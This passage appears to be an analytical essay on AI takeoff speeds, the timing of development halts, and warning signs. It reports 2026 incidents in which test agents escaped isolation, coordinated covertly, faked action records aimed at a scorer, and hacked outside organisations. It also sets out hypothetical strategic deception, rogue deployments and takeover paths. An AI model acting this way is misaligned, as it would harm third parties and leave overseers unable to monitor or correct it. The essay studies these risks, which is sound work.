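Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if the passage is short and continuous if each step is small relative to the last, so it can be both. People often say "fast" when they mean "discontinuous", which means that the takeoff contains a jump. AI that improved by 1% a day would take off continuously and be about 38 times better after a year. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this with Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one a millimetre away.

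If AI jumped past the danger threshold, governments would have no chance to stop partway, but a continuous takeoff would give them some time, and a slower one would give them more.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make this a question evidence could help settle. He proposed treating the growth of intelligence as an investment, with curves showing the return a mind gets from effort put into improving minds. Each side of the debate could then state which curves it believed in, and history might rule some of them out. His evidence included human evolution, the growth of computing power, and the record of chess programs.

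His main evidence is human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. He concludes that a small change in a mind's design can add a huge range of abilities at once. An AI project might come across such a change, add more chips, and find it had a system that could build a better version of itself.

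Christiano argued the opposing view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expects that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, someone will build slightly worse AI that already transforms the world. He thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide to AI progress because evolution did not select them for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make each system as useful as they can. Usefulness should therefore rise more smoothly.

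He also proposed an economic test. As *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) summarises it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with what Yudkowsky expects, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth.

The two men argued directly in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that they give useful warning. He pointed out that about an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. A reactor's behavior depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and a tiny, continuous change in the reactor can produce a completely different result. At a factor of 0.999, one neutron leads to about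 1,000 in total before the chain dies out, while at 1.001 the chain keeps growing until something else stops it.

Christiano replied that AI research has a measurable pace. At some point AI would double the productivity of the whole research effort, and the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. But AI would overtake human researchers when it was contributing about as much as they were, and he saw no reason for it to be improving a thousand times faster at that moment than shortly before. He expected AI's impact to be doubling in about a year at that point, rather than in weeks. He still considered an intelligence explosion very likely.

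Events since then have partly supported both of them. Christiano predicted that bad coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe, and that is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky predicted that bureaucracy would keep AI from adding much to economic output, and AI's effect on output has been small so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

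This makes Christiano's economic test a poor warning sign. Kokotajlo argued that people could lose the ability to change the outcome before growth picks up at all. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that if the AI-driven part of the economy starts out tiny, it can grow very quickly for years without noticeably raising total output, which then rises steeply just as AI becomes transformative.

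### A model of AI that improves AI

A small model shows where the disagreement lies. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research effort. The percentage growth rate of S is proportional to:

R^a × S^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but a may well be lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder improvement gets as the easy ideas run out. If b is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the pace by about 30%.

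With a fixed human staff, R stays the same and progress slows. Companies have avoided this by hiring. But if AI does the research, R rises with S. If it rises in proportion, the growth rate depends on S^(a − b), so progress accelerates if a exceeds b, slows if b exceeds a, and remains exponential if they are equal.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and they take this long:

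| a | b | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 56 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 13 months | 5 days |

None of these paths contains a jump. But if a is 1, the first five doublings take about 11 months and the next five take two. A regulator who reviewed AI once a year would find it almost 70 times better at the first review, and about five weeks later it would be a thousand times better than at the start. If nothing interfered, capabilities would reach infinity before the end of the fourteenth month. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. In reality, a shortage of chips or something else would interfere.

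The model also shows a weakness in the comparison with a reactor. Raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 moves the system from below the critical point to above it but only shortens ten doublings from 56 months to 30. A slight excess matters so much in a reactor because neutrons reproduce in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas AI models take months to develop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If the number were 1.001 and each cycle took four months, that effect would take more than 200 years to double. A takeoff as sudden as the one Yudkowsky describes would require either feedback far above the critical level or much shorter cycles.

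By the same analysis, waiting for visible acceleration is risky because AI research can become self-amplifying before progress noticeably speeds up. Progress can also be very fast without self-amplification, because companies keep adding people and chips.

### Does AI research already sustain itself?

Historical studies of software suggest that past ideas alone do not make new ones come fast enough for progress to accelerate. In the model, this means that b is above zero, so any acceleration has to come from AI doing the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite several of these studies, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years.

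Good thought an explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. In the model, an explosion follows only if a exceeds b, so even fully automating AI research would not guarantee one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing.

They measure capability on Epoch's index, where a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. Gaining one point without extra compute therefore requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort were both tripling every year, so 15% more research produces about 15% more efficiency. AI self-improvement can therefore sustain itself only if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, because each point must yield enough research to produce the next.

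The actual gain appears to be about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

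In the earlier model, a 9% gain means a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by only about 0.6%. With a and b both at 0.5 and no new staff or chips, ten doublings would take about 81 months instead of 40.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably helped research more than the early ones. The 15% requirement is also uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which includes every stage of development, is tenfold. If research effort still only tripled, the requirement would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%. But research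 effort has probably been growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Other evidence shows AI taking a larger part in research, but not how much faster this makes research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better research. Models generally optimise software better than people who have 8 to 40 hours to do it, but they still fail most of the time on complex debugging problems.

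Anthropic's research threshold, which the company declared met in November, is a doubling of the pace of progress. Growth is self-sustaining only if each doubling comes sooner than the last. If AI assistance doubled the pace and then helped no further, a capability that used to double every eight months would double every four from then on. A company could therefore meet the threshold without a takeoff ever starting, and research could become self-sustaining while the measured speed-up was still small.

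Self-sustaining growth might also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training a model takes two stages that each use half the compute, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Total compute use falls by about half, then hardly changes until someone improves the other stage. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Experiments need chips too, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than final training runs. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is improving AI but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

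*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common assumption that superintelligence in every field will soon follow the automation of AI research, because the companies are concentrating on coding and AI research in particular. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That is more reassuring about jobs than about control. A computer can also check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so hacking could be among the skills that improve fastest.

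AI progress now depends heavily on outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold, the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and the compute used to train leading models four- to fivefold. This dependence strengthens the case for an early cap, because a limit on training compute would slow progress much less once AI could keep improving its own software on a fixed number of chips.

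People disagree about how much a cap would slow algorithmic progress. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If good methods need large runs to be effective, a cap would also hold back much of their benefit. But the gap may exist because developers kept making their runs larger and so looked for methods that suit large runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

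### A halt can be urgent without a jump

Because stopping AI development takes time, an early decision to halt can be necessary even if AI improves smoothly. The argument for an early halt therefore doesn't have to assume the sudden jump in capability that Yudkowsky describes, though it is often thought to. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, give a rough idea of how much AI could change while governments were trying to stop it.

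METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the results of recent models by up to 20%. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

Suppose governments decide to stop, and large training runs actually end 24 months later. Nobody knows what the real lag would be. Start with a horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

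| Doubling time | Growth during the lag | Horizon when progress stops |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | About 130 hours, or three working weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | About 770 hours, or more than four working months |
| 89 days | 295-fold | About 3,500 hours, or over a year and a half of work |

These figures assume exponential growth, with no jump and no further acceleration. If a model that can do a few months' work alone is too dangerous to build, and the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, governments have to decide while the best model can do a day or two of work alone. If AI also sped up AI research as much as in the takeoff model's fastest case, the lag between decision and effect would last longer than the whole takeoff.

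Horizon length is only a proxy for danger. A system that excels at hacking but has a short horizon might be harder to contain than one with a long horizon that is good only at accounting. METR also has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. If Naam's criticism of its chart applies to the pace of growth as well as the level, the seven-month row may be closer to the truth than the others, or even that pace may be too fast. An 11-fold increase would still far exceed a safety margin of one model generation, if a generation means one or two doublings.

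At a four-month doubling time, cutting the lag from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth during it from 64-fold to eightfold. Even someone who opposes a halt today therefore has a strong reason to want governments to track chips and agree on inspections now, since both would let them stop faster if they later decided to. The calculation favours an immediate halt only if AI would reach the threshold during the lag. If the threshold is much further away, deciding early gives up benefits unnecessarily.

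### What each view means for a halt and a ban

If Yudkowsky is right, preparations have to be complete before takeoff begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a world in which transformative AI arrives while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away, and researchers have had to work out how to align it without any trial and error. Someone who expects this has reason to want training to stop now.

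But a sudden jump in capability would also be the hardest for a compute cap to prevent. If it came from a new idea, it might need no more compute than a permitted training run. MIRI's draft agreement restricts research partly for this reason. A ban on superintelligence alone would be weaker still, since a single training run might take a developer from a legal model to an illegal one. Such a ban would have to rely on its rules about precursors and recklessness.

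Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, describes a takeoff that is continuous but still very fast. His estimate of its length depends on how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) must increase to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do nearly all of them, and on the average speed of that increase. If effective compute had to increase by a factor of 10,000 and grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would take four years. If AI assistance raised the growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take two.

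According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and less than another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. If a halt took 24 months to take effect, governments would have to decide to halt within about two years of the 20% mark, while people still did many jobs better than any machine. Voters might find a halt hard to justify at that stage.

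A superintelligence ban could work in this case if its rules on precursors took effect early enough. The British bill's rule against automating AI research targets the feedback directly and would apply even to a small, efficient project that stayed under any compute cap. A ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed would leave no time for the lag.

Someone who expects a gradual takeoff may reject the halt altogether. On this view, weaker systems will fail in ways that researchers can learn from before stronger ones can do irreversible harm. Researchers can also test their ideas for controlling AI on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so people do not have to get everything right in advance. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the strongest version of this argument, which its authors found more persuasive than they had expected.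 They see danger in anything that makes the eventual takeoff more sudden, and a halt might do so if chips and methods accumulated in the meantime. Christiano similarly said in 2021 that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

This is a good objection to a halt that is likely to collapse, but a much weaker one to a halt that lasts until researchers know how to control the systems that come next. It also assumes that the steps come slowly enough for people to learn from each one. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but with only a few years between obvious transformation and the decisive period, and he now wants the laboratories to pause algorithmic progress.

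A gradual takeoff could also be harder to stop politically. Astral Codex Ten predicts that it will proceed through ordinary competition between companies and states, with many chances to influence events but nobody in control. Governments might then see the danger early and still have to persuade every serious competitor to give up a profitable technology at the same time.

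## Would there be warning signs, and would anyone act on them?

A gradual takeoff helps only if the danger becomes visible along the way and somebody acts on it. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence before halting AI is therefore assuming that a warning sign will appear, that people will recognise it, and that they will then stop the dangerous work in time. A warning sign here means an event or test result that shows the danger while people can still reverse it.

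Waiting works only if all three of these claims hold. If each had an 80% chance, waiting would succeed only about half the time, and even at 90% each, only 73% of the time. Several warnings would improve the odds. With three independent warnings, each with an even chance of leading to a stop, the chance that at least one would do so is about 88%. But the warnings are not independent if the same company ignores all of them for the same reason, such as the cost of stopping.

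### Why a dangerous system might give no warning

Suppose an AI system has an aim that its developers would not accept, and understands that they would retrain it if they knew. If an escape attempt has a 5% chance of success today, but the system expects a 60% chance once its developers give it more access, it does better to wait. Until then it behaves just like a system that shares its developers' aims, and its clean record helps it get that access.

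The same calculation can favour acting early. Developers often replace a model within months, and the successor may have different aims. A system that sees a 5% chance of success now and only a 2% chance later would do better to try now, and people would catch it 95% of the time. An early attempt is also more likely when there are many systems. If each of 1,200 independent systems had a one-in-200 chance of making a premature attempt, at least one would almost certainly do so. But copies of the same model may reason alike and all decide to wait.

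In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares described a failure he called the "sharp left turn", which requires no deception. Training rewards a system for good results, so the system acquires skill at getting them, along with whatever aims happened to produce good behaviour in the training situations. Soares expects the skill to carry over to new situations much better than the aims do. Experiments based on a false belief about chemistry fail wherever someone tries them, which exposes the error. But a system that successfully pursues the wrong aim receives no such correction. Its abilities might therefore extend quickly to fields where nobody trained it, without the good behaviour its makers had tested.

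*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports this with the example of human evolution, as Kraus (2025) explains in a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people ended up craving ice cream and other unhealthy food. In the chapter "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment to building a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch. The book's online supplement adds that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. A method might work on ten generations of weak systems and then fail on the first one strong enough to make failure fatal.

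### Why weaker systems might fail first

Kraus doubts there is a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to be fatal. He suspects the argument assumes a sharp advance past some threshold, and he considers such an advance far from certain. Without one, researchers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. He also questions the comparison with evolution, because evolution had no engineer to pause it, inspect the results and try out clever tests.

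Obstacles to a takeover would also be chances to catch a system attempting one. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that better security would make each of these steps harder, and that cheap AI monitors could check a system's messages for signs of malice. He finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects AI, even after a plague that lasts for years. He argues that in reality, job losses, scams and other visible harm could alarm the public well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such alarm to achieve little, because humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

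The argument that there may be no warning signs could hold even without a jump in intelligence. A system's abilities may grow smoothly while its opportunities change suddenly, for example when a company gives it control of its servers. But some opportunities are smaller than others. A system might be able to break out of a test long before it could threaten a state, and if it doesn't wait for a bigger opportunity, it will probably try, as several did in 2026.

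### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found a way to leave each other messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

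Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to do as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked mainly to learn more about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

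The investigation had limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR noted the important redactions. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. Its own account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give the following sequence:

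| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down an internal service | Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
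| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's staff saw the first sign of danger about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some refused to join, one calling it "clearly unethical". OpenAI later found that attempts to get round restrictions, which its grading had sometimes rewarded, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

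OpenAI did much worse at recognising the warning signs. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to a shared message board and noticed only after the attack. OpenAI later said that some staff had noticed, but that the people who needed to know did not understand what it meant. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

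OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That makes the failure fairly easy to fix, but it also means that a policy of waiting depends on companies turning on the right monitors before anything goes wrong.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, an average of nearly 300 an hour. Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a serious problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. At that average rate, agents could take almost 300 more actions in that hour. OpenAI wants shutdowns in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic.

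### Other companies found breaches later

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The earliest of these misconfigured tests dated back to April, at least three months before the announcement, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists a break-in by Meta's Muse, disclosed on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini. The Gemini break-ins happened in May, but Google reported them on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

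These accidents happened in hacking tests, so they are weaker evidence of how the same models would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But developers have to test models without their full safeguards to learn what they can do, so ordinary safeguards would not remove this risk.

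Britain's AI Security Institute looked for similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports the results, which the institute published on 28 September. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the kind of warning that supporters of waiting hope for, because it came from a simulation and showed a clear difference between two models.

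As more AI agents go online, it may become harder to tell whose system carried out an attack, and therefore which developer should stop. Transluce, a research laboratory, reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

### How close was it to a takeover?

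In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view of the attack, which she helped investigate. Six months earlier, models were cheating in ways such as editing a test so that they would pass. She feels that the attack was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, but instead found hundreds running joint research projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

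She expects frontier agents to be capable of establishing a rogue deployment, a hidden group of AI agents that keeps running inside a company without permission, by about the end of February 2027. Such a group could bring newer models under its influence and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to AI, the group might gain control of the company, and later of governments and armies that depended on the company's AI. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to establish the rogue deployment.

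One reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The motive matters because an agent that wants only a good test score has no reason to lie low for a year. METR found that most of the attackers wanted information about the scorer, which supports this reading. The agents that sacrificed their own chances for the group fit it less well, although they might have been trying to pass the tests collectively.

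METR also found faked records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These fakes were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but human investigators would read the same records. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool people, so she fears that this was the last clear warning. The attack is strong evidence that AI can cause harm, and may do so openly, before it can take over, but it is weak evidence about a system that has learned to wait until it can.

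### What the companies stopped

After the attack OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused the riskiest uses of frontier models on its research computers. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it announced a wider pause and said that two developments had added urgency. One was the attack, and the other was early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. More stoppages followed at OpenAI and Anthropic:

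| Announced | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic's external hacking evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
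| September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 30 November | The main training run of Anthropic's next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the August restart date, and Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI paused training because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

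OpenAI resumed training before outsiders had confirmed that its systems were secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they said they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

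On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving a release protects the public from a model but does not stop the company from using it internally, which is where the July attack began.

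Anthropic delayed training without a comparable incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Dario Amodei called the delay proactive. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that the delay could last longer if progress is too slow. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

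### What their leaders and governments said

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models' capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

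They did not agree to halt. In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices affect the risk. That is a fair objection, but early-halt advocates doubt that developers know which choices would make superintelligence safe. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI should become.

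The American government added no binding limit. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*.

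Other officials reacted more strongly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a sponsor of the American bill to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts.

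### Did the warnings work?

There is good evidence that the warnings changed what companies do. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that were using a message board to move through the company's network, but let the evaluation continue. In September, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models in response to limited internet access by one research model. It now monitors its models heavily, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Outside investigators published their findings within six weeks of OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible, whereas in the book's story of Sable, people keep blaming human hackers.

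The events also show that a company can stop its own work quickly. OpenAI began ending the tests on the day of the July alert. The long delay in stopping that Krueger fears comes mostly from the need for governments to agree, and a company acting alone can avoid it. But its competitors can continue, so it has a reason to keep any pause short.

The opposite reading rests on how little the pauses slowed the frontier. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, and it began releasing Astra six days after restarting its largest training run. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a complete stop of 25 days would make that length only about 13% shorter than it would have been without the stop. These pauses were partial, so they probably had less effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's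 standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

A short pause can be adequate. If the problem was a badly isolated test environment, and engineers repaired it in 11 days, there was no reason to wait for months. But the repair is inadequate if the deeper problem is that training produces agents that will break rules to succeed. OpenAI lists both problems. It has improved its test environments, and is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

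Success at the second task would be hard to verify because, as METR has warned, a lack of observed incidents in 2027 might only mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Verifying it would require someone with deep access to the company's systems to look for hidden activity and find none, using methods that had already caught such activity in deliberate trials.

The case for waiting would be much stronger if OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on 27 June, before its agents broke into another company. It would also be stronger if OpenAI had set conditions for restarting beforehand and let outsiders confirm that it had met them. Advocates of an early halt would have had their strongest evidence if a company had seen the attack and carried on without pausing, or hidden it. OpenAI did neither, although Google disclosed its incidents only after a journalist asked.

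The two sides also disagree about what the response should have achieved. Someone who mainly fears accidents in testing can count better isolation and monitoring as success, but someone who fears superintelligence would look for a binding halt on every leading developer, lasting until independent researchers agreed that they could control the next generation. By the start of December 2026 no government had imposed such a halt, and Anthropic still planned to begin its next main training run in January.

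## How far short of an unknown threshold should one stop?

When warnings may come too late, someone has to decide how far to go without knowing where the danger begins. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly for climate change and natural resources, and *The Economics of Tipping Points*, by Li, Crépin and Lindahl, reviews recent work. Many of the models in this field have a single planner who controls everything. The choice is hard even for that planner, and companies and states that decide separately face further problems.

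### A rule for stopping

Suppose a planner can make AI more capable one step at a time, for example by allowing one more generation of models. Each step makes everyone permanently richer by a proportion g. The danger threshold lies somewhere ahead, and crossing it destroys everything. The planner doesn't know which step will cross it but can put a probability on each.

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step did. If the world is worth 1 today, stopping keeps it at 1. One more step makes it worth 1 + g with probability 1 − h, and nothing otherwise. On average, the step pays if:

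(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1

This is the same as requiring h to be less than g / (1 + g), which is almost equal to g when gains are small. The planner should therefore continue while the proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate, and stop where the two are equal. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) extends this rule to catastrophes that destroy only part of what people have, in which case the planner compares the gain with the hazard rate multiplied by the damage.

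Suppose each step brings a gain of 2%, so that the highest acceptable hazard is 1.96%. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next five steps, the first step has a 20% chance of crossing it. Taking that step would lower the world's expected value from 1 to about 0.82. The step would need to bring a gain of 25% to break even, so the planner should stop at once.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next 100 steps. The first step has only a 1% chance of crossing it, which is less than the gain. The hazard then rises as the planner advances, because the same threshold must lie somewhere in the shrinking range that remains. It reaches 2% after 50 steps:

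| Steps taken | Hazard of the next step | Chance of having survived | Wealth of survivors | Average wealth, counting ruin as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 90% | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 1.3% | 75% | 1.64 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 50% | 2.69 | 1.35 |
| 75 | 4.0% | 25% | 4.42 | 1.10 |

A planner who follows the rule would stop after about 50 steps, accepting a 50% chance of ruin for a 2.7-fold gain. Most people would refuse that bet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). The planner accepts a similar bet because, under the rule, a world 2.7 times as rich counts as 2.7 times as good, and a 50% chance of it counts as better than keeping what people already have.

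### Wider ignorance can favour going on

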